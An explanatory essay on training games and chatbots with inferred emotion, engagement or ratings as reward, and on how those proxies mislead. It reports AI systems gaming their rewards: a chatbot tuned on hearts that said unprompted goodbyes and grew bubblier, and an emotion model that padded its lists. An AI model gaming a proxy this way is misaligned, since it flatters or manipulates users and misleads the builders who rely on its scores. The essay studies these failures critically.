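# Inferred human emotion as a reward signal: how systems are trained on it, how it fails and how to correct it

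## What it means to reward a machine for how people seem to feel

Some computer systems estimate how a person feels, or how engaged or satisfied they are, and then act to raise that estimate. Games that adjust their difficulty did this first. Chatbot companies now do something similar when they train on users' reactions. Psychologists, game designers and machine-learning researchers have all studied this, often under different names, so it helps to start with one small case and label its parts.

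A player of a platform game falls into the same pit six times. The deaths are the *signal*, something the software can record. A program uses them to compute an *estimate*, such as an 80% chance that the player is frustrated. The designers count continued play as success, so the program scores a point for every further minute the player stays. That score is the *reward*. A rule called the *policy* determines whether the game narrows the pit, removes an enemy or leaves the level alone. If the game narrows the pit, that is the system's *changed behaviour*. The player's response, such as clearing the jump, dying again or switching off, is a *new signal*, and the loop starts over.

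In this game the estimate only guides the policy, and the reward is minutes of play. Other systems use the estimate itself as the reward. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) describes a program that builds tracks for a rally driving game. The program earns reward when a track is predicted to produce a chosen pattern of excitement, based on annotations from more than 100 people. If an estimate that only guides the policy is wrong, it leads to clumsy help, and the player may leave, which lowers the reward. If the wrong estimate is the reward, training pushes the system towards whatever produces the error.

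A policy does not have to be learned. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) describes the difficulty adjustment of the 1990s and 2000s as a control loop, like a thermostat, that measures a performance signal, compares it with a target and changes a parameter to shrink the gap. Designers aimed these loops at engagement and player satisfaction, and did not ask whether players acquired any lasting skill. *Affective Game Computing*, a survey by Yannakakis and Melhart (2023), describes a loop with four phases: the game elicits a feeling, sensors pick up signs of it, a model detects it, and the game adapts to keep the player's experience "within predetermined bounds". Setting those bounds serves the same purpose as choosing a reward.

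A chatbot that Meta trained on its users' reactions has the same parts, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta AI can press on a message to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a classifier on a million examples, sampled so that one in ten had a heart, to predict the chance that a response would receive one. They then used that prediction as part of the reward for a large language model, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight had a bubblier tone, and real users left hearts 28% more often. The share of responses containing the word "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%. People tend to leave hearts on farewells, so farewells scored well, and the model sometimes said goodbye to users who had given no sign of leaving.

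The classifier in this loop predicted a tap on a screen, which the builders took as a sign of delight, so nobody estimated a feeling directly. Other researchers use a more direct estimate. In *RLVER* (2025), for example, the reward is an emotion score from a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in conversation.

### Reward, policy and proxy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A program tries actions, receives a number after them, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The number implies no pleasure on the machine's part. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, who trained software agents on people's facial reactions, give the standard definitions. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The *policy* gives the probability of each action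 in each state. The *reward* at step t is a number, r_t, and training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away keeps about 12% of its weight. Training uses only the discounted sum of rewards. If a player wakes up with regrets and no one records them, they don't enter the sum, whatever the value of γ.

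Learning from reactions is more complicated because the person has their own reward function, which the system never observes. In Cui and colleagues' formal account, the system observes only smiles, scowls or taps, whose likelihood depends on what the system did and what the person wanted. To learn from these, it needs a mapping from reactions back to wants. The researchers could build one in their experiment because they controlled the wants. They paid observers in proportion to a simulated taxi's earnings, so they knew that picking up a passenger was good news and hitting a parked car was bad. A company whose chatbot is discussing someone's divorce doesn't control what that person wants, so it can't build the mapping this way.

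So builders use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want. Han and colleagues call hearts "practical proxies" and say they do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. A heart rate ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but retention is also only a proxy for satisfaction, because people come back to things for many reasons.

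### Four things that one number can stand for

A woman plays a difficult action game until half past one on a weeknight. She is tense and annoyed for most of it, and swears at the screen. On her fortieth attempt she beats the monster that has been killing her, a rating prompt appears, and she gives the game five stars. The next morning she is tired and wishes she had stopped at eleven, as she had meant to. Then she reads that the game weakens its monsters when a player seems about to quit, and decides she would rather switch that off.

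Her *affect*, or feeling state, was unpleasant and excited. *There is no happiness in positive affect* uses the word to cover moods, emotions and simply feeling good or bad. Psychologists often describe affect along two dimensions, *valence* (from unpleasant to pleasant) and *arousal* (from calm to excited). Joy is pleasant and high in arousal, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* classes anger and stress as unpleasant and high in arousal, and sadness and fatigue as unpleasant and low in arousal. Low valence need not mean that a game has failed. Yannakakis and Paiva, in *Emotion in Games*, observe that players willingly go through frustration and fear for the sake of the experience. The feeling may also have little to do with the game. According to *Core affect and the psychological construction of emotion* (2003),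 many things inside and outside a person affect these basic states, and people have no direct access to the causal links. The woman may have brought her irritation home from work, in which case making the monsters easier would not address the cause.

Her *engagement* was high: she used the game a lot and for a long time. Engagement is behaviour, not an emotion, although the literature blurs the distinction, and Yannakakis and Paiva list it among "emotional states" with fear and frustration. It is weak evidence of feeling, even though people often stay with what they enjoy. A questionnaire study, *Video Game Addictive Symptom Level, Use Intensity, and Hedonic Experience*, found a nearly flat relation between time spent on video games and pleasure for players with few symptoms of addiction. For players with more symptoms, the relation was U-shaped, with the least pleasure at moderate amounts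 of play. Inactivity is also ambiguous. A player who does nothing for a minute may be bored, planning the next move or, as Yannakakis and Melhart point out, talking to a friend on the phone.

The same ambiguity arises with search engines. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict how satisfied people are with the AI summaries above search results. If a user clicks on a result below the summary and reads it for more than thirty seconds, the summary may have failed to answer the question, or it may have answered it so well that the user grew curious about something else.

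*Satisfaction* is the person's own rating of an interaction, usually given during it or just after. Wang and colleagues collected 6,589 such ratings through a pop-up with a five-point scale in a live search engine. The person in the example could give five stars after two hours of swearing because a rating is not a sum of moments. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction with a conversation peaked when a poor start gave way to a very stable exchange, which is roughly how her evening went.

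She withheld *endorsement*, which is approval on reflection by someone who knows how the system works and what followed from using it. It is the hardest of the four to measure, and researchers mostly study it through regret. In *Before You Scroll Again*, a one-week study of social media use, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people about 1,445 sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (the coefficients were 0.76 and 0.36). When the model included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. The sample was small, young and mostly made up of students. The gap and the regret were also both self-reported, so the link between them may be stronger than it would be if a clock had measured the time. Still, the result fits the woman's complaint, since she minded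 the hours after eleven but not the two hours before.

Regret is also an imperfect guide to what people endorse. *It's a good distraction from the mayhem of reality*, an interview study of gaming during the Covid-19 lockdowns, describes players who welcomed the extra hours but felt guilty about them because they thought other activities were more productive. Some of that guilt may be a sound judgement about how to spend an evening, and some may come from an opinion picked up from others, that games are a waste of time, which a player could drop after thinking it over.

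People's choice to keep playing or scrolling is weaker evidence of what they prefer when the app has arranged what comes next. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, found that people were more likely to regret staying when the app had pushed content of its own choosing. This finding at least partly undercuts the argument, made by defenders of engagement as a measure, that choosing to continue shows what people prefer.

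### Why builders want these signals

The appeal of using inferred emotion as a reward is mostly practical. People produce facial reactions, clicks and follow-up messages whether or not anyone collects them, so collecting them takes no extra effort from the person and doesn't interrupt them as a questionnaire would. Yannakakis and Melhart note that surveys of players' experience are common in research but rare in commercial games, perhaps because pointed questions break the immersion designers want. Another argument is fairness to users. Chatbot training usually relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues object that the annotators' priorities may not be those of the people who use the product.

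Individual signals are weak, but there are many of them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations and found that about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. They still obtained 186,000 labelled examples by filtering a large archive of such conversations and counting a relevant follow-up question as mild approval. They used these to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. It did well for a model trained on data that no annotator had to produce. On the hard part of one benchmark it beat every conventional reward model in the comparison (69.7% against 62.8% for the next best), though on another benchmark it trailed all but one.

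A more humane reason is that some distress goes unreported. About one person in ten has alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing one's own emotions. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (Lam, Xian and colleagues, 2026) studied 299 people, 50 of whom had the condition. Among those 50, a standard self-report questionnaire identified depression with an AUC of 0.35. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random depressed person above a random person who is not depressed, so the questionnaire did worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Language models reading interview transcripts reached between 0.79 and 0.96. The comparison favours the models, because the transcripts came from the same clinical interviews that supplied the diagnosis and so included people's answers to a psychiatrist's questions about their symptoms. The study doesn't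 show whether software could do as well from ordinary chat or from the way someone plays a game, but it does give a reason not to treat self-report as conclusive.

### When a higher estimate is good for someone

Sometimes all four quantities move together. If the player at the pit was about to give up in disgust, a narrower pit may calm her, keep her playing, earn a better rating and still seem right to her the next day. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* found that correlation in two large samples, so heavy use is not in itself a bad sign, though the data could not show that playing caused the well-being.

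In other cases, how a person feels in the moment differs from what is good for them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the examples of an athlete who is proud of training that hurts and a person who enjoys scrolling with a bag of snacks while knowing that it does them no good. Chatbot users also complain about correct refusals of sensitive requests. When Peng and colleagues left about 572 such complaints uncorrected in their data, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A chatbot that learned from the uncorrected scores would please those users more often. For both games and chatbots, it is hard to know when raising the estimate of how someone feels serves that person.

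## Choosing what the reward should stand for

Whether a higher estimate benefits someone depends on what the builder wanted it to stand for. Builders can decide this at the start or default to whatever the most convenient data measures. The estimate could stand for at least five things: how pleasant each moment feels, how much people use the product, how they rate it afterwards, whether they endorse it on reflection, and how their lives go over the following weeks or years.

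### Pleasure in the moment and in memory

Economists usually infer how much people value something from their choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this inferred value *decision utility* and contrast it with *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain itself. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters, although one hurts him every time he uses it.

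Experienced utility can mean two things. *Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels while it is happening, which is close to valence. *Remembered utility* is a person's verdict on the whole episode afterwards, which is close to satisfaction. In one trial of an experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, but 69% chose it when asked which they would repeat. Most of those who chose it had felt the pain ease towards the end.

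People seem to judge such episodes by the average of the worst moment and the last one (the *peak-end rule*), with little regard for how long they lasted. Among patients undergoing a colonoscopy, the peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the procedure, while the procedure's length correlated at only 0.03.

Rewarding momentary pleasure avoids these distortions of memory. Kahneman and colleagues show that, under a few plausible axioms, the total value of an episode is the sum of its moments, each suitably scaled, with early and late minutes counting equally. The discount factor in reinforcement learning breaks that rule because it favours quick benefits over late costs. There is also some support for inferring feelings from the outside. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak-end average of those estimates predicted the patients'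 own later judgments about as well as patients' reports had in the main group. But pain during a medical examination is probably easier to recognise than boredom at home.

The drawback is that adding up pleasant moments would give a low score to the woman's forty attempts at the monster, which she rated five stars. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that only pleasure matters. Their method applies only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that pleasure is the right standard.

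Remembered satisfaction is easy to collect, and it guides what people do next, since they can only learn from what they remember. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before. Those patients rated the whole procedure more favourably, and the researchers hoped this would make people more willing to come back for another. A game trained on end-of-session ratings could exploit the same effect by learning to give players an easy victory just before the rating prompt. The experiments behind the peak-end rule used short episodes in which people were passive, so the rule may describe a long evening of play less well.

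### Wanting something without liking it

Engagement is the easiest target to measure and has the most data. The main psychological objection to it comes from research on addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *"wanting"*, a pull towards the reward that cues can trigger. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull differs from a considered desire and need not be conscious. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths. In another study, people who used cocaine could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They reported that both were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more.

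Not everyone accepts that these processes are separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes a rival theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which the brain's specification of a reward produces both the effort to get it and the feeling on receiving it, so the split is only "apparent". The addiction theory is also about a vulnerable minority, so it would be a mistake to treat every popular app as addictive.

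The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the study, and grew faster with the warm versions.

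Liking and wanting rose or fell together for 63% of participants, but for 23%, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers measured wanting by asking people how sad they felt when conversations ended, so participants were aware of the feeling, unlike the wanting in the cocaine study, and some sadness at parting is normal. Even so, a system that treated growing attachment as a sign of growing enjoyment would have been wrong about that 23%.

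### Endorsement and longer-term wellbeing

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the classic account of how a person can object to their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as play another level. A *second-order desire* is a desire about desires, such as "I want to want to concentrate on my work," an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the article. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and she wants to act on the second desire. A "wanton" has no view about which desire to act on.

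Endorsement by the user resembles a well-informed second-order volition. A major advantage of this target is that the user sets the standard. If a player stays up until two and is content to be moved by her desire to keep playing, a system aimed at endorsement should leave her alone. Endorsement is hard to measure in people who have never thought about the matter, because asking them may create the opinion the builder wanted to measure. It also shifts over time, and stating it takes effort. *Compass* (2026), which presents a tool for steering short-video feeds, notes that settings based on reflective preferences need repeated manual updates while the feed keeps learning from behaviour.

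A reward based on longer-term wellbeing would track results rather than approval. Anderson and colleagues define longer-term wellbeing as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes, including reduced regret and progress towards goals, over days, weeks or longer. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fair answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single answer would reveal that.

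These results, however, arrive late and have many causes. People drop out of follow-up surveys, and close tracking of someone's life can turn into surveillance. Wellbeing can also conflict with what a person endorses. Someone may lose sleep and friends because she spends a year writing a novel, and still stand by the decision. A system trained to improve her wellbeing scores would have an incentive to talk her out of writing it.

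### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how engagement can mislead even a well-meaning company. In the paper's model, the company wants users to be better off but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2), and the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

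The user goes through a stream of items, such as short videos. Four quantities describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
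- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The authors call this *moreishness*, after the way people eat potato chips.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user is stuck until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives:

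Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. The first phase lasts two items and is worth 4. Now suppose the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

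| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | no visit | 0 |

A company that tracks only session length sees it triple, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any starting values at which the user gains from visiting, if only moreishness changes, the user gains nothing at the setting with the longest sessions. But long sessions can also benefit the user, so the company can't tell from session length alone whether the user is gaining. With p = 0 and q = 5/6, a visit again lasts six items but is now worth 12.

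Engagement can also mislead when users feel no compulsion to continue. With p = 0, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the visit lasts five items and is worth 2.5, whereas the visit in the first row of the table lasts two items and is worth 4. An example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available, it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both.

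They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best outcome available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Moreishness is not always bad, since content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. When moreishness and enjoyment rise together, the value users get can increase for a while before it falls.

The model is theoretical and contains no data on real users. It also assumes that users can forecast what a visit will be worth to them, which is why the value they get never drops below zero. If they forecast badly, they could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

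The decision to visit is better evidence of what users value than the length of the visit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) also splits the user into a rational self that decides whether to engage and an impulsive self that determines for how long. If sessions lengthen while fewer people come, the content is probably getting harder to stop consuming. The decision to visit is still imperfect evidence, because the research on wanting suggests that a cue such as a notification might trigger it too.

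### The case for trusting behaviour

A nurse comes home after a twelve-hour shift and watches two hours of silly videos. In a survey the next day, she says she would rather have watched a documentary. A defender of behaviour would argue that the survey is less reliable than her choice, because when she chose the videos she knew how tired she was and what else she could have done, and she was giving up her own evening to watch them. She gave up nothing by telling the survey she preferred a documentary.

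Psychological research supports this suspicion of reflective answers. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, reviews evidence that people asked to explain their feelings may construct an account of what they think they should feel or would like to feel. Thinking hard about a pleasure can even weaken it. So a system trained on the nurse's considered answers might offer what the nurse would like to enjoy, and end up boring them when they come home.

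Using behaviour as the signal has also produced useful results. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings produced substantial but uneven welfare gains over a uniform bestseller list. The experiment measured welfare as consumer surplus, which economists normally infer from choices. The result therefore shows that people found more of what they were willing to choose, but it is weak evidence of a benefit for anyone who doubts that choices track welfare.

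The moral objection is paternalism. A company that knows what its users keep choosing, but trains its system to give them something else for their own good, puts its judgement in place of theirs. Adults are entitled to spend their time on things that do them no good. Anderson and colleagues, who favour training for wellbeing, concede that such training builds in contested values, that coaching can become coercive, and that the resulting assistant may come across as moralising. The people who set the target will also tend to think their own tastes are better for people than their users' tastes are.

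### Replies, and what remains in dispute

People know their own lives, but they predict their feelings badly. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that people systematically underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time. People also remember their feelings badly. In the cold-water experiment, most participants chose extra pain that they had no reason to want.

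A system trained on engagement also influences people's choices, because it arranges what comes next. The charge of paternalism wrongly assumes that it leaves those choices alone. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so a system that learns from them gives those reactions extra weight. Choosing engagement as the target therefore favours people's impulses over their reflective judgement, and the builder is responsible for that choice too. This seems to me the best reply to the charge, though offering people what they take is still different from withholding it from them.

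Another reply is to let users decide. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes that people could choose at the outset between an engagement-based recommender and one that steers them towards more enriching content. Anderson and colleagues also want wellbeing modes to be optional. This removes much of the objection, but defaults and labels still steer people. The choice may also depend on when users are asked. In the dual-self model in *Recommendation and Temptation*, users would always pick the enriching system at the outset, because their reflective self makes that choice. They might choose differently if asked at midnight, halfway through a video.

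Part of this dispute is factual, since builders can measure how often behaviour and endorsement diverge, which will vary from product to product. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using scarce survey data to check whether the more plentiful engagement data can be trusted for a given kind of content. It is harder to decide which of the nurse's judgements should count when she thinks one thing at night and another the next morning, and is well informed both times. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective judgement should count. That is reasonable for someone who says she wants to stop and can't, but the assumption is much weaker for someone who merely feels she ought to have better taste.

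### Writing the target down

A team can work out most of what the reward should stand for on one page, before it looks at any data. This applies, for example, to a chatbot that people consult about their relationships.

1. Write one sentence about what should be true of the person, and when, without mentioning anything the software can count. "A month later, people see their situation more clearly and are glad they asked" is a target. "People send more messages" is a signal.
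2. Say who judges whether it is true and what they need to know first. For endorsement, the judge is the user, who should know how the company trained the chatbot.
3. Describe some cases in which the target and the easy signals disagree, and decide which outcome is the success. One user leaves annoyed by a blunt answer and is grateful a week later. Another comes back every night for the same reassurance. If the team can't agree on these, it hasn't chosen a target yet.
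4. List what the system may not do to reach the target, such as hiding information or making it hard to leave, and what the user can overrule or switch off.
5. Pick a check that will stay out of the reward, and state in advance what result would count as failure. The team might survey a small sample of users after a month and treat it as a failure if the heaviest users are the least glad they asked.
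6. Only then list the possible signals, and write beside each one how it could rise while the target falls.

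## Inferring feeling from play, bodies and words

After choosing a target and listing possible signals, a team needs a way to estimate how someone feels from those signals. Games use a *player model*, a program that predicts a player's behaviour, skill or experience from data about them. Some designers write the model by hand from a theory of emotion, for example with a rule that a faster heartbeat means excitement. Yannakakis and Paiva warn that most of these theories did not come from interactive media, and that researchers rarely check hand-written models against data. The alternative is to learn the model from examples.

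### Building a player model

*The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) describes each step for nine small racing, shooting and platform games. The researchers first collected play traces by having 124 people play each game for two minutes in a web browser. About four times a second, software logged data including key presses, score and the number of enemies on screen.

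The researchers then needed labels, meaning examples of the right answer. After each game, the players watched a recording of their play and marked how their arousal rose and fell. The game took too much attention for them to do this while playing, so the labels depend on their memory of the previous few minutes.

The researchers cut each session into three-second windows and averaged the logs within each one to get the features, the quantities the model uses to make its prediction. Some features were specific to one game, and others, such as idle time, applied to all nine. The general features did about as well as the specific ones in five of the games.

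Finally, they trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, to predict whether arousal rose or fell from one window to the next. They split the players into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. No player appeared in both training and test data, so the model couldn't score well by memorising individual players' habits. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 82.5% depending on the game, compared with 50% for guessing.

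These figures probably overstate how well the model would work in live play. The researchers left out every pair of windows without a clear change in arousal, which removed 31,204 of 40,516 pairs. A live game has no way to identify those moments in advance. The researchers also scaled each feature to its lowest and highest values in the session, which aren't available until the session ends.

### Why researchers prefer relative labels

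The players marked their arousal with a tool called RankTrace. As the recording plays, the player scrolls a mouse wheel up when the feeling grows and down when it fades, and a line on the screen traces the result. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a player who has marked one moment as very tense can still mark the next one higher.

Yannakakis and colleagues have long argued that labels like these, which compare moments, are better than absolute scores. One player may rate every level of a game between 5 and 7 for frustration, and another may never go above 3. Their scores can't be compared directly, but both players can say which of two levels frustrated them more. Yannakakis and Paiva cite a comparison in which ratings were less consistent than rankings and depended more on the order of play. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) summarises the wider case that relative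 labels are more valid and reliable and lead to better models.

The line is converted into training data by comparing windows in pairs. Suppose windows i and j have features xᵢ and xⱼ, and the player marked i as more arousing. The model receives the difference xᵢ − xⱼ with the label 1, and the reverse, xⱼ − xᵢ, with the label 0. Arousal tended to climb in most of these games, but a model can't do well just by predicting "up", because every pair appears in both orders.

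*A Novel Markovian Framework for Integrating Absolute and Relative Ordinal Emotion Information* (2021) notes that relative labels show how a feeling changes but not its level. A player whose arousal has just risen might have gone from bored to interested or from tense to panicked. A game that tries to keep arousal within set bounds has to distinguish between these cases.

Arousal labels also don't measure pleasure. *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022), which used the same tool, told players to mark "the intensity of gameplay no matter whether you like the game or not". A model trained on such labels would give equally intense delight and fury the same score.

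### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Game telemetry | Deaths, retries, pauses and pace, for every player | Whether a sixth attempt is miserable or fun |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Changes in arousal | Whether the arousal is pleasant, or whether the game caused it |
| Face | Movements such as a smile or a scowl | The feeling behind the movement, if there is one |
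| Voice | Changes in tone and pace | Anything about a person who is silent |
| Text | What people choose to write about how they feel | Feelings they leave out, and often sarcasm |
| Thumbs and hearts | A deliberate verdict from those who leave one | The reasons for it, or the views of everyone else |

Context fills some of these gaps. Yannakakis and Paiva note that a rise in skin conductance can mean frustration or excitement, so the model also needs data on whether the player has just died or finished a level. They also point out that sensors that must touch the body are intrusive and impractical for most games. Cameras and microphones are easier to install, but they record more than the player's reaction to the game, and the law limits some uses of emotion recognition.

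Combining signals helps when they agree, but words and tone can conflict, as when someone says "great" in a flat voice. Most earlier datasets gave each clip a single overall label and assumed that no signal was missing. *EmoMM* (2026), a test built from 4,000 Chinese and English clips to address these limits, labels each signal separately so that researchers can see which one a model follows when they conflict.

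### How well current models do

General-purpose AI models can now estimate emotion without special training. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025) showed several models pairs of frames from 20 shooting games and asked whether viewers' engagement, meaning a feeling of tension, excitement and readiness rather than time spent, had gone up or down. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the real cases it finds. They averaged F1 over rises and falls, so a program that always gave the more common answer scored only 0.37.

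The best set-up, GPT-4o with a few worked examples, averaged 0.60. Another model reached 0.89 on some games, but none did well consistently. These scores cover only the changes that most annotators agreed on, and exclude replies in which a model refused or gave no usable answer. The annotators also watched clips rather than playing the games, and a viewer may enjoy an in-game death that infuriates the player.

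Newer models still make many mistakes. On *E3mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.5% at naming the emotions a video evokes and 53.3% at naming the emotions people express in it. The second task is closer to what a system must do when it watches its user. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models with some of the signals missing, and none reached an F1 of 50 out of 100. Several were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models might do better, but a company that wants an estimate every few seconds for millions of users may well choose a small, cheap one.

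A model can also get a good score without recognising emotion any better. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that describes emotions in its own words. The reward measured how well those words matched human labels and ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalised and might match a label. The model began to produce long lists of emotions. The researchers fixed this by reducing the reward when the model's list was longer than the human one. Under one version of the penalty, a model that gives six words where people gave two keeps a third of its reward. The lists became short again, and the score fell only slightly, from 68.4 to 67.8.

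### Whether the estimate measures a feeling

Even a model that matches its labels may not be measuring what people feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence linking facial movements to anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link varies too much between situations, people and cultures for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

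Barrett and colleagues set out four conditions for treating a scowl as a sign of anger:

- **Reliability:** angry people scowl more often than chance would predict.
- **Specificity:** people don't regularly scowl for other reasons, such as confusion, concentration or indigestion.
- **Generalisability:** both results hold in other groups and settings, including outside the laboratory.
- **Validity:** independent evidence shows that the person really is angry.

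Studies almost never test validity. The review treats reliability rates of 70% to 90% as strong support and 20% to 39% as weak. Estimates of how often angry people scowl fall in the weak range. Barrett estimated about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), while Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures.

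Context can reverse the emotion people see in a face. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that is easy to misread without the full photograph, which shows her triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. Expressions of the same emotion also vary, even among professionals. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, and viewers judged the same faces differently once they knew the scenario.

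Other signals can also change meaning. In a virtual-reality experiment designed to make players anxious, *Affective Systems* (Croissant, 2024) found that the link between players' signals and how pleasant they felt differed between rested and sleep-deprived players. A model fitted to rested players may therefore misread tired ones, including many who play late at night.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers rely heavily on posed faces and confuse what a person feels with what others see in their face. A model trained on observers' labels learns to predict observers' opinions, so it can agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about what the person feels.

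However, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish different emotional experiences. This is compatible with the review, which also found a better-than-chance link between expression and emotion. A pattern that is clear across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment.

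### Whose feelings reach the model

Every model also depends on whose data it was trained on. Melhart and colleagues recruited the players for the AGAIN dataset through a site for paid online tasks and accepted only people who had bought video games before. About 82% lived in the United States, and 87% played daily or weekly. A model trained on their data may work less well for a beginner in another country.

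The researchers narrowed the selection further when they cleaned the data, dropping 69 sessions whose arousal lines looked too unlike everyone else's. Most of the unusual sessions they inspected came from players who had trouble with the controls, ran into glitches or misunderstood the task, so the filter was reasonable. But it would also remove someone who simply reacted differently, and players who struggle with the controls are the ones a frustration detector most needs to recognise.

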